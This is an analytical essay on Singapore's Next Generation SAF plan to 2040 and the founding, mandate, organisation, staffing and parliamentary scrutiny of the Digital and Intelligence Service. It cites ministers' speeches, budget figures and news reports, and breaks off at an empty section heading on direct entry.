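# The Next Generation Singapore Armed Forces and the role of the Digital and Intelligence Service

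## Singapore's plan for its armed forces to 2040

The Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) has four services, each with its own chief, budget, training and careers: the Army, the Republic of Singapore Navy, the Republic of Singapore Air Force and, since October 2022, the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS), which works on military intelligence, networks and cyber defence. The Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) is rebuilding the SAF under a plan that runs to about 2040, and calls the result the Next Generation SAF, or Next Gen SAF. Most of what the public knows about the plan comes from two defence ministers, Ng Eng Hen and, since 2025, Chan Chun Sing. They have announced its parts in the Committee of Supply debate, Parliament's yearly debate on each ministry's budget.

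The SAF has a core of career soldiers, known as regulars, but conscription supplies most of its personnel. Young men serve two years as full-time national servicemen (NSFs), then return to civilian life as NSmen, who remain liable for call-up. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, Chan (2026) said the SAF can mobilise 250,000 NSmen.

### Three constraints

Ministers justify the plan by pointing to Singapore's shortage of territory, people and resources. Chan told Parliament that the country has no hinterland to give early warning of an attack and no room to fall back and regroup. Its air and sea routes pass through other countries' airspace and waters. It has few natural resources and depends on trade, so disruption abroad hurts it quickly. Its population is too small to fill the ranks with regulars and volunteers alone, which is the argument for keeping national service.

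Only the shortage of people has a forecast. In *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Ng (2019) said that MINDEF had designed the future force to work with a third less manpower after 2030. PIONEER, the SAF's magazine, reported from an interview with him that summer that falling birth rates would reduce manpower by a third by 2030, rather than after it.

The fall so far is much smaller. *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing* (Chan, 2026) reports that an average of 19,100 NSFs entered the SAF each year from 2016 to 2020, and 17,300 each year from 2021 to 2025. That is a drop of about 9 per cent. The comparison is rough because yearly intake is not the same as total manpower, but on these numbers most of the expected decline is still to come. The decline does not look temporary. In *Speech by Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong*, Gan (2026) warned that the citizen population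 will start to shrink by the early 2040s unless the government takes new measures.

MINDEF has long considered manpower when buying equipment. Ng (2022), in *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, traced this concern back about three decades and gave the example of a radar for locating enemy weapons that needs 30 per cent fewer people than earlier models. In 2019, Ng said the army's new howitzer would need three men instead of the nine needed for the old one, and the navy's new combat vessels would sail with about half the crew of a modern frigate.

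### How the plan got its name and its date

Ng introduced the name "Next Generation SAF" in March 2017. The SAF had already been through one long reform, the "3rd Gen" transformation. In *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Ng (2017) argued that it had to transform again for a world of less predictable great powers, terrorism and cyberattacks. He set no end date but guessed that the work would take 10, 15 or even 20 years.

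The 2040 date was settled in stages. In mid-2018 Ng was laying out strategies for a "post-2030" force, as Tham and Teo reported in *Doing More with Less, SAF Plans for Smart Platforms and Tech*. In the 2019 budget debate he spoke of the SAF "of 2030 and beyond" and tied it to SG75, the 75th anniversary of independence, which falls in 2040. By March 2022 the anniversary had become the deadline, and Ng (2022), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*, listed what each service would have "by 2040" and used the label "SAF 2040". The closest to an official definition is in MINDEF's *Committee of Supply Debate 2022* (2022), which describes a force that takes shape by 2040, is more networked, and can operate on land, at sea, in the air and in the digital domain. MINDEF uses "digital domain" to mean networks, data and online information, treated as a place of conflict.

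The plan looks ahead to 2040, but most of the big purchases described below are scheduled to arrive around 2030.

### What each service is to have

The 2022 list included F-15 and F-35 fighters and a new generation of unmanned aircraft for the air force. Singapore first sought four F-35s as a trial purchase, with an option on eight more. It chose the F-35B, which can take off from a short runway and land vertically. In *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Ng (2020) called this an important feature for a country short of land. MINDEF took up the option in 2023 and added eight F-35As, the version for ordinary runways, in 2024, making 20 in all. *Building a future-ready SAF*, a *Straits Times* timeline by Zachariah and Yeo (2024), gave the delivery dates as 2026 for the first four, 2028 for the next eight and around 2030 for the F-35As. The older F-16s are to retire from the mid-2030s,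 according to MINDEF's *Committee of Supply Debate 2023* (2023).

The air force is also replacing the Fokker 50 aircraft it has used to watch the sea lanes since 1993. Yong (2026) reported in *SAF to develop "high-low" mix of capabilities* that the air force will buy three Gulfstream G550 surveillance aircraft to work alongside the Boeing P-8A, a larger patrol aircraft.

For the navy, the list had Invincible-class submarines, unmanned vessels and the Multi-Role Combat Vessel, a warship built to carry and control unmanned craft in the air, on the surface and underwater. Ng also said a fully unmanned system would replace the navy's mine-clearing ships from 2027.

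In 2025 Singapore raised its planned submarine fleet from four boats to six. Ng (2025), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*, explained that submarines spend a lot of time in maintenance because they work under intense pressure, so a fleet of four leaves too few at sea. He said most navies that operate submarines have more than four, including those of Australia, Indonesia and Vietnam. MINDEF had also waited to see whether boats built and launched in cold German waters would perform in the tropics. Two had arrived in Singapore by then, and Ng judged them proven.

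Both naval programmes have run late. In 2019 Ng expected all four original submarines by 2025 and the first combat vessel around the same year. By 2025 he expected the four submarines to be operational around 2028. The first combat vessel was launched only in October 2025, and a ship is launched well before it is ready for service. According to Yong, six combat vessels are planned, and the second is due to be launched in the third quarter of 2026.

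The army's items on the list were new infantry battalions, armoured tracked carriers and howitzers. The army was also about to field its first battle group equipped with the Hunter, a new armoured fighting vehicle. The main addition since then is the Titan, a wheeled infantry fighting vehicle that Ng announced in 2025. It has counter-drone equipment and a 30mm cannon that the crew fires by remote control. MINDEF has chosen a design from the local firm ST Engineering, and the army expects the first deliveries in 2028. The army's HIMARS rocket launchers are to get more capable rockets.

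### The 2026 categories

Chan kept these purchases but in February 2026 sorted the SAF's capabilities into four kinds: conventional, cheap-asymmetric, cyber and classified. The 2022 list was organised by service.

Conventional capabilities are the ships, aircraft, vehicles and troops that would fight a war, and Chan still called them the core of deterrence. Cheap-asymmetric capabilities are low-cost systems, especially drones, that let a weaker side do damage out of proportion to their price. Cyber capabilities cover attack and defence through computer networks, though Chan spoke in public only about defence and training. Classified capabilities are those the SAF does not disclose, and Chan said it would announce acquisitions "at a time of our choosing". The four categories overlap, since a cyber capability may well be classified too, and nobody outside government can judge how much the classified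 category holds.

His reason for the wider range was that hostile states and groups now apply pressure without going to war. A cyberattack on a highly digital country, for example, is hard to attribute and unlikely to bring a full military response. The SAF therefore needs responses short of war as well as the means to fight one.

Under its "high-low" mix, the SAF will keep buying expensive conventional systems and add cheap ones from the commercial market, especially drones and digital tools. Part of the reason is cost. Ng had told Parliament a year earlier that a hundred drones of the kind the Houthi movement fires over the Red Sea cost about $15 million, while defending against them costs nearly $250 million. Chan also concluded that the SAF cannot fire a missile at every drone.

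He also said that unmanned systems, which he would rather call "remotely piloted", still need people, though of a different kind. If he is right, drones will ease the shortage of conscripts less than some people hope.

### What it costs

Defence spending has risen much faster than ministers forecast. The totals below are from the Ministry of Finance's *Analysis of Revenue and Expenditure* (2026).

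| Financial year | Defence spending (S$ billion) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13.3 | 2.7% |
| 2021 | 15.3 | 2.4% |
| 2022 | 17.0 | 2.4% |
| 2023 | 19.4 | 2.8% |
| 2024 | 20.8 | 2.7% |
| 2025 (revised) | 23.4 | 2.9% |
| 2026 (estimate) | 24.9 | 3.0% |

In March 2022 Ng planned to spend S$16.3 billion on defence, an increase of 6.5 per cent. He described the rise as a one-off to restart projects, training and exercises that COVID-19 had interrupted, and expected spending to grow by 3 to 4 per cent a year afterwards, in line with inflation. In 2025 he asked for S$23.4 billion, up 12.4 per cent. He again said the increase was to catch up on projects that the pandemic and broken supply chains had delayed, and he expected smaller increases from 2026.

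Delay can explain only part of this. Ng (2021), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*, put the underspending in 2020 at about S$1.5 billion. If the budget planned for 2022 had grown by 4 per cent a year, the 2025 budget would have been a little over S$18 billion, about S$5 billion less than it was. The extra fighters and submarines must account for some of the gap, and higher prices probably do too, but the published totals are not detailed enough to separate the two. Nishanth and Sankar (2026), in *Singapore announces defence budget increase*, noted that S$23.29 billion of the 2026 budget goes to the SAF, a sum that combines equipment, maintenance and pay.

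The 2026 increase of 6.4 per cent is smaller, as Ng had said it would be, but still well above the old forecast. Chan has since replaced that forecast with a looser one. He expects defence spending to grow about as fast as the economy, barring major shocks, and says the government will spend more if it has to.

### Intelligence, networks and cyber defence before 2022

C4I is the military abbreviation for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence, the functions that let units see, decide and act together. For more than 20 years the SAF treated these as support for the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Military Intelligence Organisation and Joint C4 did much of this work, and a wider "C4I community" grew out of them.

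Cyber defence was in the Next Gen plan from the start. In the 2017 speech that introduced the name, the first new item was a cyber command, ahead of technology laboratories and a training city. Ng cited the attack that cut power to part of Ukraine in the winter of 2015, the long campaign against Estonia and the hacking of the Democratic National Committee in the United States. MINDEF had also just disclosed a breach of its own I-net system.

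A deputy secretary, a senior civil servant in the ministry, would lead the new command, the Defence Cyber Organisation. Its four formations, each under a commander of at least colonel's rank, would set policy, train cyber units, monitor the networks around the clock and look for weaknesses. Ng planned for about 2,600 soldiers in the long run. Two years later, the numbers in training were still small. Ng reported a first batch of 59 full-time national servicemen (NSFs) in cyber roles, with another 80 to 90 to follow that year, and plans to hire more than 300 regulars and civilian experts in a first phase. By then, response teams were ready to help other government agencies during attacks on critical systems.

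In 2020 MINDEF reorganised the chain of command. Ng announced an integrated cyber command and said that building it was "as important as raising another service". An officer titled Chief C4I would answer for it directly to the Chief of Defence Force, the head of the SAF, as the service chiefs do. This made a military officer responsible for cyber operations, whereas a civil servant had headed the 2017 organisation. The restructuring also made detecting and warning of terrorist plots a core mission of the SAF's intelligence units. Ng expected the whole effort to take some years.

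By March 2021, the SAF had a Cybersecurity Task Force under Chief C4I. Ng said it had improved the SAF's ability to monitor its networks and seek out attackers. MINDEF had also opened a "Digital Factory", where its own staff write software with designers and product developers. After long debate, it had decided to put even classified information on cloud systems, housed on its own premises. A year later, Ng told Parliament that the cyber force was still too small for the SAF's needs and proposed turning the C4I community into a fourth service.

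## The ministers' case for a fourth service

Ng proposed a fourth service on 2 March 2022, six days after Russia invaded Ukraine. After listing what the Army, Navy and Air Force would have by 2040, he asked MPs whether they could be satisfied with leaving such a force to the next generation. He answered "almost there, but not quite". Ng said the force still had a gap in the digital domain and needed a fourth service to complete it. Five months later, he brought the bill to create that service and made the argument at greater length in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen at Second Reading* (Ng, 2022). Parliament debates a bill's purpose at its second reading.

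### The argument step by step

Ng first argued that digital attacks have physical effects, and cited two from 2021. In May, a ransomware attack locked up the Colonial Pipeline company's data and caused fuel shortages on the US east coast. In October, a hack of the payment system at Iranian petrol stations left drivers unable to fill up. In August 2022 he added an attack on Vodafone that had cut mobile service for millions of people in Portugal, and said attacks on water systems, hospitals or air traffic were "not unthinkable".

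He then argued that hostile states combine such attacks with force. He had been warning Parliament about this "hybrid warfare" since 2015, and now used Ukraine as his example. He read out parts of a *Financial Times* article published ten days before the invasion. It described constant cyberattacks on Ukraine since 2014 and reported that experts expected more before or during a physical assault. One computer scientist compared malware already in Ukrainian systems to a bomb planted in a house, harmless until someone sets it off.

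These cases are a good reason to take digital attacks seriously, but they are less useful for deciding who should deal with such attacks. The Colonial Pipeline attack was a crime against a private company. The article also listed Ukraine's weaknesses: too few cybersecurity experts in the public sector, weak regulation, a limited ability to respond and poor coordination between agencies. A new branch of the armed forces could help with the response, but it could do little about regulation and would give the government one more agency to coordinate.

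Ng dealt with part of this problem in August, when he said that cyber threats occur in the thousands or even millions each day, but that the SAF had to worry about the ones meant to undermine Singapore's sovereignty or security. The distinction is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because a defender may not know who is behind an intrusion, or what they want, until long after it begins.

Ng then turned to the SAF's own organisation, comparing the C4I units' supporting role to logistics and maintenance. The units had monitored for terrorist threats at National Day parades and at the 2018 summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un. From 2014 to 2016 their imagery analysts worked in Kuwait with the coalition fighting ISIS. Ng said the units now carried direct responsibility as well, citing terrorism as an example. He recalled that people had called the attacks of 11 September 2001 a failure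 of intelligence, and said good intelligence had helped Singapore's Internal Security Department foil a plot by the militant group Jemaah Islamiyah. But the department is a civilian agency, so its success is evidence that intelligence matters, though not much evidence for how the military should organise its own.

Ng concluded that a service of their own would give the C4I units a clearer mission, make them directly accountable and help them build up their capabilities. It would also help them recruit, since people could make a career in it. The new service would need specialists the SAF did not usually look for, in psychology, linguistics, anthropology and geography as well as computing, because it had to understand why hostile groups act as they do. It would also have to be much bigger than the existing digital force. If that force was a battalion, Ng said, the SAF needed several brigades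 or even a division.

He did not claim that Singapore was already under this kind of attack. In March he told MPs that intelligence sources had found no orchestrated attempt to subvert the country by hybrid means, and in August he said the agencies had detected no such campaign in the digital domain. He argued that Singapore should start early because a force takes years to build. These statements did not cover ordinary hacking or spying, and MINDEF itself had disclosed a breach five years before. Even so, they are now dated, because in February 2026 the government revealed that a group known as UNC3886 had targeted the major telecommunications operators in an espionage campaign the previous year, as the opposition MP Gerald Giam (2026) recalled in *Speech by Gerald Giam On MDDI*.

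Ng also said that starting the service "alone would serve as a deterrent". He did not explain how, and the claim is hard to believe. Attackers who expect to stay hidden have little to fear from a new service, and the telecoms campaign took place more than two years after the DIS was set up.

### Why a service and not a joint command

Ng argued by analogy that since the SAF has an army for the land, a navy for the sea and an air force for the air, it should have a dedicated service to "raise, train and sustain" troops for the digital domain. This is the weakest step in the ministers' case, because a country can accept that the digital domain is a battleground and still choose a joint command, a headquarters that runs operations with people borrowed from the existing services.

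The analogy works for people, because a cyber specialist, like a pilot, needs different training from an infantryman. It works less well for the domain, because the army can leave the sea to the navy but cannot leave its networks to somebody else when it uses them for nearly everything it does. The usual argument for a joint command is that work cutting across all the services should have a headquarters that does the same.

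The SAF had already planned an integrated cyber command in 2020, with the Chief C4I at its head. According to *High-level panel to be formed to build integrated cyber force*, a news report on the announcement, the Chief of Defence Force would remain in charge of mission outcomes. So the SAF could have had much of the focus and accountability Ng wanted without a new service. His complaint in 2022 that the cyber force was too small is a reason to add people, but it does not settle what kind of organisation they should join.

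Ng said that MINDEF and the SAF had explored "various options" before concluding that a fourth service was best. He named none of them in either speech, and MINDEF's fact sheet on the decision doesn't list them. These documents don't show whether MINDEF considered a stronger joint command or, if so, what it would have cost and why MINDEF turned it down.

The better argument for a service concerns careers. People posted to a joint command still depend on their home service for promotion and may do better by going back to it, whereas a service promotes its own people. Ng made this point when MPs pressed him on the shortage of technical talent, according to the news site Mothership (2022). He called the shortage a "serious challenge" and said that putting the DIS on a par with the Army, Navy and Air Force was the best way to attract the people it needed. Someone who joined it could become its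 chief or even Chief of Defence Force. A joint command would struggle to match this advantage, but the argument is about hiring and keeping people, and it would hold whether or not the digital domain resembles land, sea and air.

Ng also cited foreign precedent, telling Parliament that other countries had reached the same conclusion. His example was Germany, which he said had created a Cyber and Information Domain Service in 2017 by bringing together its Communication and Information Systems Command and its Geoinformation Centre. Singapore likewise meant to build its service largely out of existing units, but Ng overstated the parallel. The German body began as an "organisational area" of the armed forces, which had its own chief but ranked below the army, navy and air force. Germany made it a full service only in 2024. In 2022, the German example therefore supported putting digital forces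 under one chief more than it supported making them a service. Ng also offered no evidence on how well the German arrangement had worked.

### The two jobs of the new service

Ministers gave the DIS two independent jobs. One is to defend the digital domain, and the other is to support the Army, Navy and Air Force by giving them intelligence, connecting them and helping them use digital technology.

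MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2022), published with the March speech, distinguishes fairly clearly between old and new work. The DIS would "retain and continue" to provide early warning and operational intelligence, and to improve the links that let the SAF fight as a networked force. It would also take charge of the SAF's digital defence, meaning cyber defence, electronic protection of networks and systems, and "psychological defence", which MINDEF explained as strengthening servicemen's commitment and resilience.

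Ng argued for a separate service almost entirely on the grounds that the digital domain needed defending. In August he said the C4I units' existing responsibilities would stay with the DIS, but that "the battleground" had changed. He called the fourth service the force on the front line. Yet in the fact sheet, MINDEF assigned it the digital defence of the SAF's own networks, systems and servicemen. For the wider country, Ng said the DIS would work closely with the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), the civilian body for national cyber defence, and with the Home Team (the police and other agencies under the Ministry of Home Affairs). The comparison with the older services was already somewhat weak, because an army does not normally share the front line with the police.

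The speeches gave less attention to the DIS's role in connecting the other services, but that role matters more to the 2040 plan, which is for a networked force. MINDEF also expected the DIS to concentrate on cloud computing, data science and artificial intelligence, and said this would speed up the whole transformation. New warships and fighters benefit from that work even if nobody attacks Singapore's networks.

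The two jobs can also conflict. They need many of the same engineers, and the staff who keep the other services connected do the kind of support work that Ng said the C4I units had to grow beyond.

### What the law changed

The *Singapore Armed Forces and Other Matters Bill* had its first reading in Singapore's Parliament on 4 July 2022 and passed on 2 August. It amended the Singapore Armed Forces Act of 1972, which Parliament had last changed in 2009. Much of the bill was unrelated to the digital domain. It raised the fines that military courts and disciplinary officers can impose, let the SAF settle minor offences with a fine instead of a trial, and allowed military exercises in water catchment areas.

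The clauses on the DIS were short. They added it to the services listed in the Act and changed other statutes so that its members legally count as soldiers. They also created the post of Chief of Digital and Intelligence Service. Like the other three service chiefs, the holder sits on the Armed Forces Council, which governs the SAF under the Act, and has the legal authority to lead their service in a conflict.

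A second bill amended the Constitution. Singapore's President acts on the Cabinet's advice in most matters but can refuse certain senior appointments, including those of the Chief of Defence Force and the service chiefs. Ng (2022) explained in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen at Second Reading* that the amendment gave the President the same discretion over the new service's chief.

The 2022 changes settled the new service's rank but left the scope of its work open. None of the DIS provisions that Ng described gave the service new powers to investigate, intercept or intrude. In 2007, by contrast, Parliament amended the same Act to give the SAF legal powers for security operations in support of civilian authorities, as then defence minister Teo Chee Hean (2007) explained in *Speech by Mr Teo Chee Hean, Minister for Defence, at Second Reading*.

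### The objections in Parliament

No speaker from the Workers' Party, the main opposition party, opposed the DIS itself. Its leader at the time, Pritam Singh, objected only to the President's role. Singh (2022), in *On the Constitution Bill*, argued that an elected President with blocking powers could cause gridlock, especially if a new government had just defeated the long-ruling People's Action Party. His party wanted to return to an appointed President without such powers. He said it would therefore vote against the constitutional amendment but support the other bill. Ng defended the amendment as consistent, since the President already had this discretion over the other service chiefs, but that does not answer an objection to the discretion in all four cases.

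In *The SAF Bill*, Giam (2022) warned that the Army, Navy and Air Force might come to think of everything digital as the DIS's problem. He compared them to ordinary companies, which have had to become technology companies in some form to survive, and asked Ng which digital responsibilities would belong to the DIS. Ng had partly answered this in his opening speech, where he said the DIS would advance the SAF's digitalisation "as a networked force", but he did not say which digital responsibilities the other services would keep.

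Giam also asked how the DIS would differ from the CSA and the Home Team's technology agency, and how these three and the Government Technology Agency would avoid duplicating work. On this, Ng had said only that the DIS and the national agencies would "leverage one another's strengths", without explaining how they would divide the work. Chan similarly told Parliament in September 2025 that the DIS works closely with other agencies and key private organisations to defend critical infrastructure. In a later speech (*MDDI*), Giam was still asking whether there were protocols for bringing in the DIS when an attack put national security at imminent risk.

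Two MPs raised oversight. Giam expected the DIS to have considerable power to intrude on the private lives of an adversary's officials, and asked what would stop a present or future government from turning it on citizens. He suggested that MINDEF send confidential reports to a cross-party committee of Parliament, which could question it in private. In *The Singapore Armed Forces and Other Matters Bill*, Dennis Tan (2022), also of the Workers' Party, said he had full confidence in the armed forces but asked for clear written regulations on surveillance and investigations, especially in peacetime and when the DIS works with another agency. A committee like the one Giam proposed could check whether personnel followed such regulations.

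Giam's most technical point was about "zero-days", software flaws that the maker has not yet found or fixed. Someone who discovers one can use it to break into other people's systems, but only while it stays secret. Giam assumed that the DIS would build the means to attack as well as defend, though he said he would not ask Ng to confirm this. The DIS would then have a reason to keep such flaws secret, but Singapore's power stations and banks may run the same software as an adversary, and secrecy leaves them exposed too. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools that probably belonged to the US National Security Agency, and some of them exploited flaws in products that protect American companies.

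The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. An agency that wants to keep one secret must argue its case before a board that includes departments responsible for protecting infrastructure. Giam proposed that Singapore set up its own process. This was his strongest proposal because it follows from the design of the service. If the DIS both defends and attacks networks, its commanders have an interest on each side of the decision, so someone outside the service should have a say.

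Ng's replies, as Mothership reports them, are mostly about staffing. He said Singaporeans would form the core of the service, which partly answered Giam and Tan, who had both asked whether foreigners could serve. When Giam asked whether the DIS would worsen the private sector's shortage of technical staff, Ng "completely agreed" that the shortage was acute and said the government would work to enlarge the supply. He also repeated that the C4I units would now be "directly responsible and accountable" for protecting the domain. Mothership reports no answer from him on a digital silo, parliamentary oversight, rules for surveillance or the disclosure of flaws, though its report is short and he may have said more. But Ng used "accountable" to mean that the DIS would answer for results within the chain of command, while Giam and Tan were asking whom it would answer to outside that chain.

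### From missing piece to one of six arms

The ministers' description of the DIS has changed since March 2022. Ng then presented it as necessary to complete SAF 2040, but he also said it would "complement" the other three services, and MINDEF called it the "logical next step" for the C4I community in its fact sheet. By August Ng was placing it in a "continuum of improvements" going back 57 years. In *SAF sets up new Digital and Intelligence Service*, written for PIONEER when the DIS began work that October, Teo Jing Ting (2022) called it a key milestone and a consolidation of existing capabilities. In November Ng told Parliament it was "another milestone".

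By March 2025 Ng was citing the DIS as proof that the SAF's structure was adapting. He told MPs that militaries should not prepare to fight the last war, and that a military's structure and platforms show whether it is adapting. He said the DIS's readiness to form two new commands showed progress. The commands closely match the jobs set out in 2022. The SAF C4 and Digitalisation Command (SAFC4DC) works on the networks and software that all the services use, and the Defence Cyber Command (DCCOM) defends against attack. Ng gave DCCOM a wider task than the 2022 fact sheet had, making it responsible for dealing with hostile digital threats against Singapore from states and other groups.

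Ng also offered proof besides the DIS. In the same speech, he announced a drone warfare centre in the Air Force, a similar one in the Army and a group to develop defences against drones. He had also begun his account of the SAF's progress with submarines, fighters and vehicles before turning to the DIS.

In February 2026, Chan said Singapore's defence capability must have "six arms": the Army, Air Force, Navy and DIS, along with the defence technology community and the defence industries. He added the last two because Singapore needs to make things it cannot buy, and to produce them quickly in a crisis. He could now list the DIS beside the older services without arguing that it belonged there. The list also includes others who share the DIS's work, since software and AI are as much the business of the defence laboratories as of the DIS.

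"Central" therefore fairly describes the DIS's role in Ng's March 2022 account, if it means that the plan could not be complete without the DIS. The word is too strong for his 2025 speech, where the DIS was the leading example of reorganisation among several. It fits Chan's speech least, because Chan treated cyber as one of four kinds of capability and used the word "core" only for the conventional forces.

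## How the service is organised, staffed and used

The DIS began in October 2022, mostly with units the SAF already had. Its chief is now Major-General Lee Yi-Jin. MINDEF also gave the service a "Chief Expert", who maintains discipline, as a sergeant major does in the Army, and oversees how its specialists develop.

Three staff departments in the 2022 structure handled intelligence policy, digital plans and cyber policy, and answered to both the DIS chief and the Chief of Defence Force. The DIS was never quite a service like the Army, because part of its headquarters also worked for the whole SAF. Ministers had decided against a joint command, but they kept this feature of one.

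The service now has five commands, which it lists in the Digital and Intelligence Service's *Our Commands*.

| Work | October 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Joint Intelligence Command | Joint Intelligence Command |
| Cyber defence | Part of the SAF C4 Command/Cybersecurity Task Force, with policy in a separate Cyber Staff | Defence Cyber Command (DCCOM) |
| Networks | SAF C4 Command/Cybersecurity Task Force | SAF C4 and Digitalisation Command (SAFC4DC) |
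| Software and AI | Digital Ops-Tech Centre, outside the commands | SAFC4DC |
| Electronic protection and psychological defence | Digital Defence Command | Digital Defence Command |
| Training | DIS Training Command, planned for 2023 | DIS Training Command, inaugurated in November 2026 |

### The 2025 reorganisation

In 2022 a single command both ran and defended the SAF's networks, while a separate staff department set cyber policy. In March 2025 MINDEF gave the command's two jobs to separate commands. The Cyber Defence Group left the old command and merged with the Cyber Staff and a cyber test centre to form DCCOM. The rest of the old command became SAFC4DC, which also took in the software engineers of the Digital Ops-Tech Centre.

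MINDEF said that one command would bring together all the cybersecurity units, and the other would bring together hardware and software so that it could carry a digital project from start to finish. Another advantage, which MINDEF did not mention, is that the people who look for weaknesses in a network no longer work for the commander responsible for keeping it running. The drawback is that two groups who need each other quickly during an attack are now in separate commands.

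DCCOM also brings policy and operations under one officer. Quek (2025) noted in PIONEER that its commander, Colonel Clarence Cai, is also the Defence Cyber Chief. DCCOM was the fourth arrangement for the SAF's cyber forces in eight years, after those of 2017, 2020 and 2022. Each may have improved on the one before, but none lasted long enough for outsiders to judge how well it worked.

### What the commands do

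The Joint Intelligence Command gives MINDEF and the SAF early warning and the intelligence they need for operations. In 2022 it had one group for imagery and another for counter-terrorism. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own intelligence staffs, which work with the command.

Most of this work is secret, but MINDEF has disclosed a little about the command's Open Source Unit, which President Tharman Shanmugaratnam visited on 3 November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *President Tharman makes inaugural visit to Digital Intelligence Service's Open Source Unit* (2026), the unit monitors news and other information on military and security developments worldwide and natural disasters in the region. It keeps SAF commanders up to date so that they can make timely decisions. Its staff include conscripts and NSmen.

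DCCOM defends the networks of MINDEF and the SAF. Two of its groups were new in 2025. The Cyber Threat Intelligence Group assesses threats and warns of them early. The Cyber Protection Group works outside the military on critical information infrastructure (the computer systems that essential services such as power and telecommunications depend on). MINDEF described the group's role as supporting the CSA "when called upon".

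When he inaugurated the command, Ng said that accountability for external threats "falls squarely on the SAF, never mind the division of labour between agencies". He expected people to blame the SAF if a foreign attacker disabled the country's networks. His statement is hard to reconcile with MINDEF's description, because the SAF does not own or run the civilian networks and enters them as the CSA's partner.

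The Digital Defence Command is the least visible of the five. One part works on electronic protection, or keeping people, facilities and equipment working under electronic attack, and the other works on psychological defence. The command develops measures in both fields and helps the other services build them into their daily routines, so its results should appear mostly in those services' units.

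SAFC4DC's C4 Operations Group runs the SAF's strategic networks, and a second group plans and manages the IT that supports operations. The command also includes the Digital Ops-Tech Centre and the SAF AI Centre.

Lee inaugurated the DIS Training Command on 6 November 2026, three years later than MINDEF had expected. AsiaOne's *SAF's Digital and Intelligence Service launches new training command* (2026) lists its six fields as cybersecurity, C4, digital skills, electronic protection, information defence and intelligence. The command will also give NSmen structured training, which matters because skills in this area go out of date quickly.

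The service's new training command has three main units, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *国防数码防卫与情报军新设训练指挥部 教军人用AI提取情报* (2026): an intelligence training institute, a cyber defence school, and a school for continuing education that works with universities and companies. Two of the intelligence institute's four schools came from the SAF's existing military intelligence institute. The other two, for open-source work and for intelligence technology and analysis, should open in April 2027. The technology school is to teach soldiers to use cloud systems, large data sets and AI models. Ng gave training as one reason for creating a separate service, but the training command is still incomplete four years on.

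### Who serves in it

The regulars include many "military experts", uniformed specialists with their own ranks. In *Speech by Minister of State for Defence, Mr Desmond Choo*, Choo (2026) dated their career scheme to 2010, long before the DIS, and said it also covers engineers and medical staff. The DIS began with three kinds of expert: C4 Experts, who write software and defend networks; Military Intelligence Experts, who collect and analyse information; and systems engineers, who keep communications and sensors running.

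Defence Cyber Experts, the civilian counterparts of the C4 Experts, handle forensics, threat intelligence and penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weak points). Other civilians work on research, mapping and networks.

Conscripts can join through two work-study schemes. The cyber scheme began in 2018 and lasts three or four years, during which participants monitor threats, respond to incidents and earn university credits. The digital scheme lasts four years and gives participants half the credits for a degree in computing or data science at Nanyang Technological University. They can then finish the degree in two more years. Those who sign up do full-time national service and then serve as regulars, as Chan (2026) explained in *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing to Parliamentary Question*. This gives the SAF at least one more year of service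 from people it has just trained.

The DIS looks for recruits even earlier through the Sentinel Programme, which teaches cyber skills to students. In *SAF Expands Cybersecurity Student Talent Development Programme to Include AI Skills*, MINDEF announced plans to add AI modules from 2026.

Under the Enhanced Expertise Deployment Scheme, the SAF can move an NSman to a unit that needs the skills he has gained in his civilian job. *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Zaqy Mohamad* (2026) gives the example of a government software engineer who had been a driver in a transport battalion and now works on SAFC4DC's digital systems. The scheme does not cover full-time conscripts. A further *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing to Parliamentary Question* (August 2026) says it exists to recognise expertise that people gain after full-time service.

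Most recently, in February 2026, MINDEF announced Sectoral Cyber Defence Teams of regulars and NSmen, each assigned to a sector of critical infrastructure. The SAF planned to start deploying the NSmen in June to support the CSA. MINDEF wants the teams to help sectors prepare for advanced attackers, whereas earlier units mostly responded after an incident.

The design makes sense because power stations and telephone networks run on different equipment, and someone who works with one all year knows things a soldier would take years to learn. But it may not add as many defenders as it seems to. Zaqy's example for the telecoms team was a threat intelligence manager at the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the telecoms regulator. In a real attack on the telecoms companies, IMDA and the SAF would both need him at the same time.

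### How large the force is

In March 2022, Ng said he wanted to expand the digital force from a "battalion" to brigades or a division. This expansion did not include the intelligence units, as Mothership (2022) places the remark straight after his complaint that the Defence Cyber Organisation was too small. A battalion usually has 500 to 1,000 soldiers, a brigade several thousand, and a division 10,000 or more.

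No published figure shows how much the DIS has grown. Yong (2022) reported in June that details of the force's size would come later, but MINDEF's main fact sheets on the service since then give no total. The names of its units are not a reliable guide to size either. By October 2022 MINDEF was calling the Cyber Defence Group a "brigade-equivalent", less than eight months after Ng had compared the whole digital force to a battalion. The label probably describes the group's place in the chain of command more than its headcount.

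In March 2025, Ng said the SAF had deployed about 500 NSmen, who serve part-time, across DCCOM and SAFC4DC. This is the only useful figure on the service's size, and it is equivalent to a small battalion. It excludes regulars, civilians and full-time conscripts, so the full force is larger, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it is closer to one brigade or three.

The redeployment scheme will not close the gap alone. Chan said that about 1,000 NSmen a year had shown interest in the past three years and that the SAF had redeployed about 20 per cent of them, or some 200 a year. They went to medical, legal and communications posts as well as digital ones. Even if all of them joined the DIS, filling a brigade of 3,000 would take about 15 years, and NSmen usually finish their service after ten. Giam had asked what was holding the numbers down, but Chan answered only that the SAF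 matches people's skills to its openings. This implies that either most volunteers lack the right skills or there are too few posts for them.

### The case for direct entry

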